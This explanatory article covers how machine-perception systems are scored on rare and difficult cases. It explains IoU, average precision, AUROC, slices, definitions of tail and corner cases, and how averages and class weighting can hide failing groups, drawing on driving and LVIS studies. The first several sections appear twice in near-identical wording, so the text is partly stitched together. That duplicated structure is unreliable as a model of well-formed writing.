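# Testing machine perception on rare and difficult cases

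## What does a perception test measure, and what counts as a tail case?

Machine perception is the use of computers to turn sensor data, such as a photograph, an X-ray or the point cloud from a laser scanner (lidar), into a description of what is there and where it is. Most current systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Developers run the network on labelled examples, the training data, and adjust these numbers to reduce its errors. They then run it on labelled examples they kept back, the test set, and compute a score. A system can score well and still fail on particular kinds of object or scene, often ones that are rare in the test set. Engineers speak of the long tail, edge cases and corner cases, but they do not all use these terms in the same way.

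### Tasks and scores

A photograph from a car's front camera shows a street with some parked cars, a van and four pedestrians, one of them mostly behind the van. Classification attaches labels to the whole image, such as "contains pedestrians". Detection draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object and labels it. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel, so two people who overlap in the picture form a single pedestrian region. Instance segmentation also separates the two people. *Computer-vision based analysis of the neurosurgical scene*, a systematic review, defines the same four tasks for images of brain surgery.

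To score a detector, evaluators compare its output with the right answers, or ground truth, which human annotators have usually drawn by hand. For this photograph, the ground truth is four boxes round four pedestrians. The detector returns its own boxes, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, and none will coincide exactly with an annotator's box. Evaluators measure the overlap by computing the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 10 units wide and 20 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 2 units too far right, they share 8 × 20 = 160 square units and together cover 240, so the IoU is 0.67. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual threshold as 0.5, and a predicted box with an IoU above that is a true positive. A predicted box that matches no true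 box is a false positive, and a pedestrian without a matching box is a miss, or false negative. When two predicted boxes match the same pedestrian, only the more confident one counts as a true positive, a rule set out in *A novel method for object detection using deep learning and CAD models* (2021).

Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Both depend on how confident a box must be before anyone counts it. Suppose that the detector returned five pedestrian boxes for the street scene:

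| Confidence | What the box contains | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | pedestrian | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | pedestrian | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | litter bin | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | pedestrian | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.30 | poster | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) condenses the table into one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. A simple way to compute it is to take the precision at the moment when each pedestrian turns up, put zero for a pedestrian who never does, and average: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. Real evaluations pool the boxes from thousands of images, and benchmarks differ in how they smooth the curve. They then average the AP of every class into the mean average precision, or mAP. (AP also depends on how many objects a group contains, which complicates comparisons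 between large and small groups.)

Segmentation can use IoU directly, computed on pixels instead of boxes. The share of correct pixels is a bad substitute. If pedestrians fill 1% of the picture, a program that labels everything as background gets 99% of the pixels right but has an IoU of 0 for pedestrians. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for medical imaging, discourages pixel accuracy for this reason.

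A common measure for classifiers that score whole images is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. If three images with pedestrians score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two without score 0.6 and 0.1, the image with a pedestrian scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

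### Slices and tail cases

All these measures can also apply to part of the test set. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a slice as a group of examples that share an attribute, such as photographs taken at night. A model underperforms on a slice when its expected score there is lower than its expected score elsewhere by more than a margin ε. The tester chooses ε, which was 10 points of accuracy in the paper's experiments with trained models. In the street scene, "pedestrians mostly behind something" is a slice with one member and a recall of 0/1, against 3/3 for everyone else. One person is very weak evidence, but the calculation is the same for larger slices.

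A slice can be any size, but a tail case is an input that is rare, either in the data or in use. These two kinds of rarity can differ, because a dataset may be a poor match for the deployment distribution, which is the inputs a system meets in use, with their real frequencies. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which introduces a dataset of driving scenes, counts night driving as long-tail because 88% of its scenarios took place by day, although night driving is not rare in the world.

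### Rare, difficult, costly, unfamiliar

"Edge case" may refer to an input that is rare, that is difficult, that has serious consequences if missed, or that is unlike the training data. These properties tend to occur together, which is presumably why people confuse them, but each can occur alone.

An aircraft low in the camera's view is rare. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) uses it as an example of something that a driving system may be unable to predict but that is irrelevant to driving in most cases. If the training set contains some aircraft and this one stands out against a clear sky, it is rare but not difficult to detect, important to driving or unlike the training data. A parked car 100 metres away, behind two others, is difficult to detect because the sensor picks up so little of it. Such cars are common on streets and in training sets, and the vehicle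 will get a better view long before the car matters. An adult crossing ten metres ahead in daylight is common, familiar and easy to detect, but it is especially important that the system does not miss them. An ordinary dry street seen through a newly fitted camera with a different colour balance is merely unlike the training data. Every image differs from those in training, yet a detector may still find every car.

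*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022), a study from the robotaxi company Waymo, defines an object as rare when the model is unsure for lack of similar training examples, and as hard when the sensor data are ambiguous, as with a heavily occluded object. More examples should resolve the model's uncertainty about rare objects but do little for hard ones. In the study's experiments, extra training data chosen by the model's own errors consisted mostly of hard objects and did not improve the detector. I would not treat "hard" as a fixed property of an object, though.

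## What does a perception test measure, and what counts as a tail case?

Machine perception is the branch of computing that turns sensor data, such as a photograph, an X-ray or the cloud of points from a laser scanner (lidar), into a description of what is there and where it is. Most current systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by running the network on labelled examples, the training data, and correcting its errors. They then score it on other labelled examples, the test set, which they kept out of training. A system can score well and still fail on particular kinds of object or scene, often kinds that are rare in the test set. Engineers talk about the long tail, edge cases and corner cases, but they don't all use these terms in the same way.

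### Tasks and scores

A photograph from a car's front camera might show a street with parked cars, a van and four pedestrians, one of them mostly behind the van. Classification attaches labels to the whole image, such as "contains pedestrians". Detection draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object and labels the object. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel, so two people who overlap in the picture form a single pedestrian region. Instance segmentation also separates the two people. *Computer-vision based analysis of the neurosurgical scene*, a systematic review, defines the same four tasks for images of brain surgery.

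To score a detector, evaluators need the right answers, or ground truth, which human annotators usually supply. For this photograph, the ground truth is four boxes round four pedestrians. The detector returns its own boxes, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. These rarely coincide exactly with the annotators' boxes, so evaluators compute the intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. If the true box is 10 units wide and 20 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 2 units too far right, they share 8 × 20 = 160 square units and together cover 240, so the IoU is 0.67. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) gives 0.5 as the usual threshold, and a predicted box above it is a true positive. A box that matches nothing is a false positive, and a pedestrian without a matching box is a miss,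 or false negative. *A novel method for object detection using deep learning and CAD models* (2021) explains that when two boxes match the same pedestrian, only the more confident one counts as a true positive.

Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Both depend on how confident a box must be before it counts. Suppose that the detector returned five pedestrian boxes for the street scene:

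| Confidence | What the box contains | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | pedestrian | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | pedestrian | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | litter bin | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | pedestrian | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.30 | poster | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) condenses the table into one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. A simple way to compute it is to take the precision at the moment when each pedestrian turns up, put zero for a pedestrian who never does, and average: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. Real evaluations pool the boxes from all the test images, and benchmarks differ in how they smooth the curve. They then average the AP of every class into the mean average precision, or mAP. (AP also depends on how many objects a group contains, which complicates comparisons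 between large and small groups.)

Segmentation can use IoU directly, on pixels instead of boxes. Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labeled correctly, is a bad substitute. If pedestrians fill 1% of the picture, a program that labels everything as background gets 99% of the pixels right but has an IoU of 0 for pedestrians. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for medical imaging, discourages pixel accuracy for this reason.

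A common measure for classifiers that score whole images is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If three images with pedestrians score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two without score 0.6 and 0.1, the positive image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

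### Slices and tail cases

Evaluators can compute any of these measures on part of the test set. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a slice as a group of examples that share an attribute, such as photographs taken at night. A model underperforms on a slice when its expected score there is lower than its expected score elsewhere by more than a margin that the evaluator chooses. The paper's experiments with trained models used a margin of 10 points of accuracy. In the street scene, "pedestrians mostly behind something" is a slice with one member and a recall of 0/1, compared with 3/3 for the other pedestrians. One pedestrian is very little evidence, but the calculation is the same for a slice of a thousand.

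A tail case is an input that is rare in the data or rare in use, and an input can be rare in one but common in the other. The inputs a system meets in use, with their real frequencies, form its deployment distribution, which a dataset may match badly. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a dataset of driving scenes and counts night driving as long-tail because 88% of the scenarios took place by day, though night driving is hardly rare in the world.

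### Rare, difficult, costly, unfamiliar

People who write about edge cases may mean inputs that are rare, difficult, harmful to miss, or unlike the training data. These properties tend to occur together, which is presumably why people confuse them, but each can occur alone.

An aircraft low in the camera's view is rare. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) uses it as an example of something that a driving system may be unable to predict but that is irrelevant to driving in most cases. If the training set contains some aircraft and this one stands out against a clear sky, it is rare without being difficult, important or unlike the training data. A parked car 100 metres away, behind two others, is difficult to detect because the sensor picks up so little of it. Such cars are common on streets and in training sets, and the vehicle will get a better view long before the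 car matters. An adult crossing ten metres ahead in daylight is common, familiar and easy to detect, but is also what a system most needs to detect. Images of an ordinary dry street from a newly fitted camera with a different colour balance are all unlike the training data, but a detector may still find every car in them.

In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, a study from the robotaxi company Waymo, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) call an object rare when the model is unsure for lack of similar training examples, and hard when the sensor data are themselves ambiguous, as with a heavily occluded object. More examples should reduce the first kind of uncertainty but do little for the second. When they chose extra training data based on the model's errors, the selection favoured hard objects, which by their account did not help the detector. Hardness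 also depends partly on the sensors used. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) reports that adding camera images to lidar particularly improves accuracy on finely divided rare classes, which sparse laser points alone barely distinguish.

Published definitions combine the four properties in different ways. *nuReasoning* (2026), another driving dataset, used an AI model to assess 30-second clips and counted a clip as high-value long-tail data only if the unusual element clearly changed how the car drove, such as by making it brake or swerve. This definition mixes rarity with consequence, and it would exclude a clip in which the car should have reacted to an odd object but didn't. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of AI safety methods, found two rival uses of "corner case": inputs that cause wrong behaviour, and rare combinations of input values. It adopted the first.

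In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in training, even if it is common on the road. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. The definition is useful, but he stretches it when he writes that any mistake by a self-driving car, barring an equipment defect, is by definition an edge case on which the car had too little training. No error could then count against the definition, and it cannot account for Jiang's ambiguous objects, which more training would not resolve.

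Researchers need to test whether unfamiliar scenes are difficult for a model. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) acknowledges that current models may already handle the scenes in little-used datasets, and tests this possibility. In a preliminary study, the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 made reasoning errors on data from northern Europe and India. The paper concludes from these errors and a trial of the segmentation model SAM3 that such data can expose real limitations. These examples show that some unfamiliar scenes are difficult for recent models, but not how many.

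### Where the rarity sits

The simplest tail cases are objects from rare classes. The *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023), a collection of driving data, includes wheelchairs, strollers and road signs that warn of polar bears. In a test on this dataset, the 3D detector CenterPoint found cars consistently, but its average precision (AP) was below 10% for nearly half of the classes analysed. Rarity may not explain all of these low scores, since the test included objects up to 250 metres away, and a stroller looks very small at that distance. A separate test on traffic signs left out every class with fewer than ten signs in the validation set, so it did not score the rarest signs.

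Rare cases can also occur within a single class. Jiang and colleagues give the examples of irregularly shaped vehicles and pedestrians in Halloween costumes, and they measured the effect using vehicle size as a proxy for rarity. Vehicles between 3 and 7 metres long made up 96.18% of the total. A detector with full training labels had an AP of 0.900 on these and 0.602 on vehicles over 7 metres. *M4World* (2026) gives an extreme example of a rare variant, a truck hauling large trees, for which hundreds of thousands of hours of driving logs yielded fewer than five clips. Whether something is a rare class or a rare variant depends on how finely the annotators define classes. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* points out that "child" is a rare class in some label sets and is arguably a subclass of "pedestrian".

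Fog and glare are rare conditions that alter the whole image but not its contents. Sometimes every element is ordinary and only the combination is rare. Koopman's example is a stop sign, a pole and a person. If the pole stands in the ground and the person is resting a hand on it, a car should stop, let the person cross and go on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay put until the worker turns the sign round. *Edge case* (2022), from the British standards body BSI, defines an edge case as a single rare but plausible value of one parameter, while BSI's *Corner case* (2020) defines a corner case as a rare combination of two or more. Few writers on machine learning follow this distinction.

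### Corner cases as gaps in the training data

Automated driving researchers have long sorted corner cases by example. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) sorts them into five levels: pixel (such as overexposure), domain (weather or location), object, scene and scenario. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) still describes the field in similar terms. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025), Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann object that such lists ignore a given model's training data. They note that one earlier taxonomy treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some automated driving systems on sale work only in traffic jams.

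Their replacement starts from the training set and the probability distribution P that its images x and labels y define. A new image with its label is a corner case if and only if

P(x, y) ≈ 0,

that is, if it falls where the training data are close to absent. They distinguish two kinds. In a semantic corner case the label and one patch of the image have a density near zero while the image as a whole looks familiar: a bear on an otherwise normal road. In a covariate corner case the image as a whole has a density near zero while the labels are familiar: the usual cars and pedestrians, in snow, for a model that has only ever trained on clear days. Both can hold at once. The older pixel and domain levels become covariate cases, and the object and scene levels become mostly semantic ones, with the proviso that a known object in an odd place is no corner case for a model indifferent to location.

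Schmidt and colleagues' formula fits the within-class tail badly. They mean semantic cases to include unknown variants of known categories, but the formula requires a rare label, so it excludes an oddly shaped truck with the very common label "vehicle".

Taken literally, the main formula would also make every new photograph a corner case, since none is identical to a training photograph, so it needs some measure of how close images are. Schmidt and colleagues use the network's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together for similar images. For covariate cases, they estimate how dense the training embeddings are around the new one. They trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images without bad weather, and tested how well this density separated its images from those in other datasets. On a scale of 100, the AUROC was 99.89 for a dataset of real fog, rain, snow and night,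 99.78 for Indian roads, and 99.86 for A2D2, which they describe as a minor shift. A nearly perfect score therefore shows that the images are different, but not necessarily that they are more difficult.

Results were more encouraging for artificial fog. The AUROC rose from 67.81 at the lightest of three fog levels to 87.21 and then 98.50 as the fog thickened, while the mean IoU of one segmentation model fell from 75.79 to 73.64 and then 68.49. Light fog was hard to distinguish from the training data, but it also did little harm to segmentation. Schmidt and colleagues report strong correlations between the two trends, though a correlation across three fog levels is weak evidence.

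One advantage of the definition is that it suggests a remedy, which is to train on the corner cases. But once a model has trained on fog, fog is no longer a corner case, even if the model still performs poorly in it. Similarly, a pedestrian half hidden behind a van is not a corner case if the training set has thousands of examples, even if the model regularly misses such people. Eyuboglu and colleagues give a medical example. Some models that look for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays have learned to rely on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment, so they often miss patients without one. The cause is a misleading correlation, which can affect a slice of any size. Eyuboglu and colleagues also list wrong labels as a cause of failing slices.

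The formula also leaves out the consequences of an error. Under it, an aircraft over the road is a corner case for a model trained on Cityscapes, which contains no aircraft. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* excludes the aircraft because the paper's definition requires a relevant object in a relevant location. Schmidt and colleagues also exclude risky scenes that the model has already seen in training, such as a row of parked cars from which a child might run out. They argue that the missing information in these scenes is not in the image, and that the car has to adapt its driving.

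Waymo's failures around school buses, which are common on American roads, may fall outside what a perception test measures. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars might slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on. The company believed that an update on 17 November had already made the cars better than human drivers in this situation. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. Koopman takes the persistence of the problem as a sign that further training does not always fix a failure. These events don't prove that the cars failed to see the bus. If they slowed for it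 first, they might well have passed a perception test on school buses.

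## How can a high average score hide a failing group?

Suppose a test set of 10,000 photographs contains 9,500 ordinary ones and 500 tail cases. A classifier labels 9,310 of the ordinary photographs and 300 of the tail cases correctly, so its accuracy is 9,610 out of 10,000, or 96.1%. A reader who sees only that figure cannot tell that the classifier got 40% of the tail cases wrong.

### The arithmetic of an average

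In general, suppose that a test set of n examples divides into slices that do not overlap. Slice k has n_k examples, and the model gets c_k of them right. The overall accuracy is the total number of right answers divided by n, and it splits up as follows:

overall accuracy = Σ c_k / n = Σ (n_k / n) × (c_k / n_k) = Σ w_k a_k

Overall accuracy is the sum of w_k a_k over all slices, where w_k is a slice's share of the test set and a_k is the model's accuracy on that slice. A change in accuracy on one slice therefore changes the overall score only in proportion to the slice's share. If a slice makes up 5% of the test set and accuracy on it falls from 60% to zero, overall accuracy drops by 3 points. If tail cases make up that 5%, a model that fails on all of them can still score 95% by getting every other case right.

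The same arithmetic can put the model that is worse on the tail first:

| | Common cases (95%) | Tail cases (5%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 60% | 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 60 = 96.1% |
| Model B | 99% | 45% | 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 45 = 96.3% |

On 10,000 photographs, model B makes 75 more errors than model A on tail cases and 95 fewer on common ones. Model A would have the better average if tail cases made up more than 6.25% of the test set, so the ranking depends on their share, which perhaps nobody chose deliberately. Model B is the reasonable choice if the test set matches the deployment distribution and every error does equal harm. The average misleads when tail cases are more common in use than in the test, or when errors on them do more harm.

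Such reversals also happen with real models. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Hair colour and sex divide the photographs into four groups. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Standard training minimises the average error, while group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the error on the worst-performing group. With standard training, the network scored 95.8% on average and 37.8% on its worst group. With group DRO, it scored 93.5% on average and 86.7% on its worst group. Choosing by the average would favour standard training, which scored 2.3 points higher overall but 48.9 points lower on the worst group.

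Both networks had a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped them from fitting the training set perfectly. Without it, both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group, because each network got nearly every training image right, leaving almost no errors for group DRO to reduce.

The paper's other image dataset, Waterbirds, shows the effect of the weighting. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appeared over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. In the test set, they placed half of each kind of bird on each background, because the small groups would otherwise have had too few images to measure. They then computed average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set. A standard network had an average accuracy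 of 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%.

An average score depends on how much weight each group gets. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that standard training on Waterbirds averaged 98.08% when the four groups were weighted by their shares of the training data, and 88.09% when they were weighted equally. On CelebA, the two averages were 95.33% and 81.18%.

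### Why AP cannot compare groups of different sizes

An evaluator who suspects a weak slice can score it separately. For accuracy this is straightforward, but AP also depends on how many objects the slice contains. Suppose that there are N objects, and that at some confidence threshold the detector has a recall of R and makes F false positives. It has then found RN objects, so its precision is

P = RN / (RN + F).

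The test set of PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of photographs from Flickr, contains 4,528 labelled people and 244 cows. If a detector finds half of the people and half of the cows in these images, and makes 100 false positives for each class, its precision is 2,264 / 2,364 = 0.96 for people and 122 / 222 = 0.55 for cows. Average precision (AP) averages precision over the objects, so it is also lower for cows.

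A rare class can have as many false positives as a common one. Many false positives come from the background and other kinds of object, and the test images contain just as much of these whichever class the evaluator scores. False positives are also hard to assign to a slice within a class. A poster that the detector mistakes for a pedestrian has no occlusion level, so an evaluator who scores heavily hidden pedestrians separately may have to count all the false pedestrians against a handful of true ones. The slice would then have a low AP even if heavily hidden pedestrians were as easy to detect as any others.

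Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012), in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, proposed a normalised precision that uses the same formula but replaces the real number of objects, N, with a constant 742.8, which is 0.15 times the number of test images. In the example above, this gives 371.4 / 471.4 = 0.79 for both people and cows. They then averaged the normalised precision over the objects, as for ordinary AP.

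Normalising AP can reverse a conclusion. One detector, FGMR (the initials of its developers), had an AP of 0.410 for people and 0.214 for cows, which suggests that people were easier to detect. After normalisation, the figures were 0.214 for people and 0.311 for cows.

Normalised precision is useful for comparing how hard each group is for the detector, but it does not predict what a user will see. If cows are rare in use, a larger share of the detector's "cow" boxes will be wrong, and ordinary precision reflects that.

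Whole-image classifiers have a similar problem when evaluators use the area under the precision-recall curve, which many prefer to the AUROC when positive examples are rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the AUROC weights all false positives equally, whereas the precision-recall area gives more weight to false positives with high scores. Examples from a group with few positives tend to have low scores, so improvements for that group raise the precision-recall area less.

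In one of their simulations, 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive. A program repeatedly tried 15 small random reshufflings of the model's scores and kept the one with the best overall result. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, but choosing by precision-recall area made the ranking within the 1% group worse. Experiments on four real datasets, all tables of records rather than images, gave mixed results where the groups had similar rates of positives, and showed a bias towards the group with more positives where the rates differed widely. The AUROC avoids this bias, but an overall AUROC can still hide a failing slice, such as patients without chest drains, whose collapsed lungs some classifiers miss.

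### Large weaknesses with small effects on the score

Hoiem and colleagues used their normalised AP to study which objects the detectors of their time had trouble with. They tested two families of detector, FGMR and VGVZ, which relied on hand-designed image features and were later replaced by neural networks. For seven of the 20 classes, including aeroplanes, cats and chairs, one of the researchers graded every object's occlusion as none, low, moderate or high, where "high" meant that many parts were missing or about 75% of the object was hidden. They also ranked the objects in each class by size, labelling the smallest 10% extra-small, the next 20% small, and so on.

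Occlusion severely reduced detection scores. For aeroplanes, the VGVZ detector's normalised AP fell from 0.49 with no occlusion to 0.23 with low, 0.08 with moderate and 0.00 with high occlusion. The newer version of the FGMR detector averaged 0.323 over the seven classes at the best occlusion level and 0.103 at the worst, but its score for all objects together was 0.277. If every object had been as easy to detect as those at the best level, that score would have risen by only 0.046 (0.323 − 0.277). Hoiem and colleagues concluded that complete robustness to occlusion would add 0.05 or less to the overall AP, because the most difficult cases were uncommon.

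The same calculation for size gives 0.445 − 0.277 = 0.168, more than three times as much. Small objects were difficult, and the detectors missed nearly all the extra-small ones, but the comparison also depends on how the researchers formed the groups. They defined sizes by rank, so the two smallest groups always held 30% of the objects, while the heavily occluded group held only as many as happened to be in the photographs. A test set of crowded streets would give occlusion more weight, unless its rules treated the most hidden people as ignored objects, which do not affect the score.

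Hoiem and colleagues feared that this arithmetic would distort research. Someone who halved the losses from occlusion would raise the overall score by about two points, and might give up on a good idea because another method did slightly better on ordinary objects. They recommended measuring such work on occluded objects. We can learn little about current detectors from their figures, but an uncommon group still has a small effect on the overall score.

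### What averaging over classes repairs

Detection benchmarks usually average AP over classes, which avoids the simplest form of the problem, where common classes outweigh rare ones. In the VOC test set, people make up about 38% of the labelled objects and cows 2%, but each of the 20 classes counts for 5% of the mean. A detector that fails on cows therefore loses as much as one that fails on people.

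Within each class, however, common cases still outweigh rare ones. Suppose that 5% of the people in VOC are in unusual positions, such as crawling. They would make up 1.9% of all objects and have the same weight in the overall recall. In a class-averaged recall, their weight would be 5% of one twentieth, or 0.25%. Averaging over classes makes this group less visible because it reduces the weight of the large class they belong to. AP does not divide into slices so neatly, but the effect is similar. The unusually long vehicles in the Waymo study would likewise barely affect the AP for vehicles, however much weight that class received.

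In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) distinguish class imbalance in training data, where some labels are rare, from attribute imbalance, where some properties are rare among examples with the same label. They trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, and found that the methods helped with some kinds of imbalance but not others. A method that improves results on rare classes may therefore do nothing for rare variants within a class.

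### LVIS and the competition between classes

*LVIS* (Gupta, Dollár and Girshick, 2019) applied class averaging to a much longer tail of rare classes. The benchmark covers more than a thousand classes of object in photographs from COCO, an older benchmark with 80 classes. Checking every image for every class would have been impractical, so for each class, annotators marked every example in one set of images and confirmed that a second set contained none. The benchmark scores the class only on these two sets. The designers also limited the frequent classes, so that no class had marked examples in more than 1% of the images.

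According to *MosaicFusion* (2023), version 1.0 of LVIS has 1,203 classes, of which 337 are rare (1 to 10 training images), 461 common (11 to 100) and 405 frequent (over 100). *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Dave, Dollár and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 3.6 labelled objects per rare class in the evaluation data and 569 per frequent class. These figures imply that the rare classes contain about 0.5% of the objects but determine 28% of the score. An object in a rare class counts roughly 160 times as much as one in a frequent class, and a single lucky detection can greatly change its class's AP. Partly for this reason, the LVIS test server returned only the overall AP.

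Dave and colleagues found that classes still affected each other's scores in practice, although class averaging should make them independent. To keep the computation manageable, the LVIS scoring software accepted at most 300 boxes per image across all classes, and detectors submitted those with the highest confidence. Boxes for one class could therefore displace boxes for another.

An example from the paper shows how a detector can raise its mean score by replacing a correct box with a less certain one. Suppose the limit is two boxes, and a detector has two boxes for class A that are certain to be right and one for class B that has an 80% chance of being right. If it submits the two most confident boxes, the AP is 1.0 for A and 0 for B, so the mean is 0.5. If it replaces one of the A boxes with the B box, the AP is 0.5 for A and an expected 0.8 for B, which raises the expected mean to 0.65.

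The trick also worked on the real benchmark. Dave and colleagues took Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector, and kept only its 10,000 most confident boxes for each class across the whole dataset before applying the limit of 300 per image. This left more room for rare classes. Without any change to the model, AP on LVIS rose from 22.6 to 23.8, and AP on rare classes rose from 12.6 to 15.5. When they instead raised the limit to 10,000 boxes per image, AP on rare classes reached 19.8, because the detector had been finding many rare objects that the lower limit cut off.

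Their corrected AP removes the per-image limit on boxes and accepts up to 10,000 boxes per class across the whole dataset. They used it to reassess several techniques for long-tailed detection. Some change the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, and others change how often rare classes appear in training.

| Change to the detector | Gain in original AP | Gain in corrected AP |
|---|---|---|
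| Federated loss | +2.4 | +0.8 |
| Balanced group softmax (a loss) | +2.2 | +0.3 |
| Class-aware sampling of training images | +0.8 | −1.3 |
| Larger network (ResNeXt-101) | +3.9 | +3.2 |

The new losses had raised the detector's confidence in rare classes relative to frequent ones, so more boxes for rare classes fit within the limit. Without the limit, most of the advantage from the new losses disappeared, while the larger network kept most of its advantage.

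Better ranking across classes can still be useful. If a program displays every box with a confidence above 0.5, that score should mean much the same for a horse as for a cowboy hat. The original AP rewarded this consistency only by accident, and the corrected AP does not measure it. Dave and colleagues therefore added a pooled AP, which is computed from a single precision-recall curve for the boxes of all classes. The Federated loss raised pooled AP by 2.2 points, so it improved the ranking across classes, while the other losses raised it by at most 0.4.

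However, pooling gives every object the same weight, so frequent classes dominate the score again. When Dave and colleagues adjusted the confidences class by class with a standard technique called Platt scaling, the pooled AP rose from 27.8 to 29.5, but the pooled AP for rare classes fell from 16.1 to 13.1. As with models A and B, the version with the higher overall score did worse on rare classes.

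The choice of measure still affects rankings on LVIS. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) describe a model from Meta that outlines every object matching a short phrase. Without training on LVIS, it had an AP of 48.5 for its outlines. The researchers prefer a different main score because AP does not show whether a model's confidences are usable. Their score counts only predictions with a confidence above 0.5 and combines how well the model outlines the objects with how reliably it recognises whether an image contains them. A version of the detector OWLv2 that had partly trained on LVIS beat another detector, LLMDet-L, by 43.4 to 36.3 on AP but lost by 29.3 to 35.1 on the new score.

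### The worst slice

Another approach is to report the lowest score of any slice. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) calls this worst-group accuracy, and also defines group-balanced accuracy, which gives every group the same weight. Model A beats model B on both measures, with a worst-group accuracy of 60% to 45% and a group-balanced accuracy of 79% to 72%.

The mean, the class average and the worst-slice score can each favour a different model. Suppose that a test contains 900 vehicles, 45 of which have odd shapes, and 100 wheelchairs. Three detectors find the following percentages of each:

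| | Detector C | Detector D | Detector E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vehicles (855) | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| Odd-shaped vehicles (45) | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| Wheelchairs (100) | 60 | 75 | 65 |
| Mean over all objects | **92.9** | 91.8 | 90.0 |
| Average of the two classes | 78.3 | **84.3** | 78.9 |
| Worst slice | 50 | 30 | **65** |

Detector C has the highest mean score because it is best at ordinary vehicles, but it misses 40% of the wheelchairs. Detector D has the highest class average because it is best at wheelchairs, but it misses 70% of the odd-shaped vehicles. Detector E has the best worst-slice score, but it misses 51 ordinary vehicles, about six times C's 9. The worst-slice score can hide even larger losses on common cases. A classifier with 70% on common cases and 61% on tail cases would rank above model A on this score, although model A has 98% and 60%.

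A worst-slice score also covers only the slices someone has defined. If Sagawa and colleagues had grouped the CelebA photographs by hair colour alone, they would have scored blond men together with the more numerous blond women. Approximate groups can still help in training. When the researchers replaced sex with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, group DRO reached 78.9% on the worst of the original four groups. This was below the 86.7% it reached when trained with those four groups, but more than twice the result of standard training.

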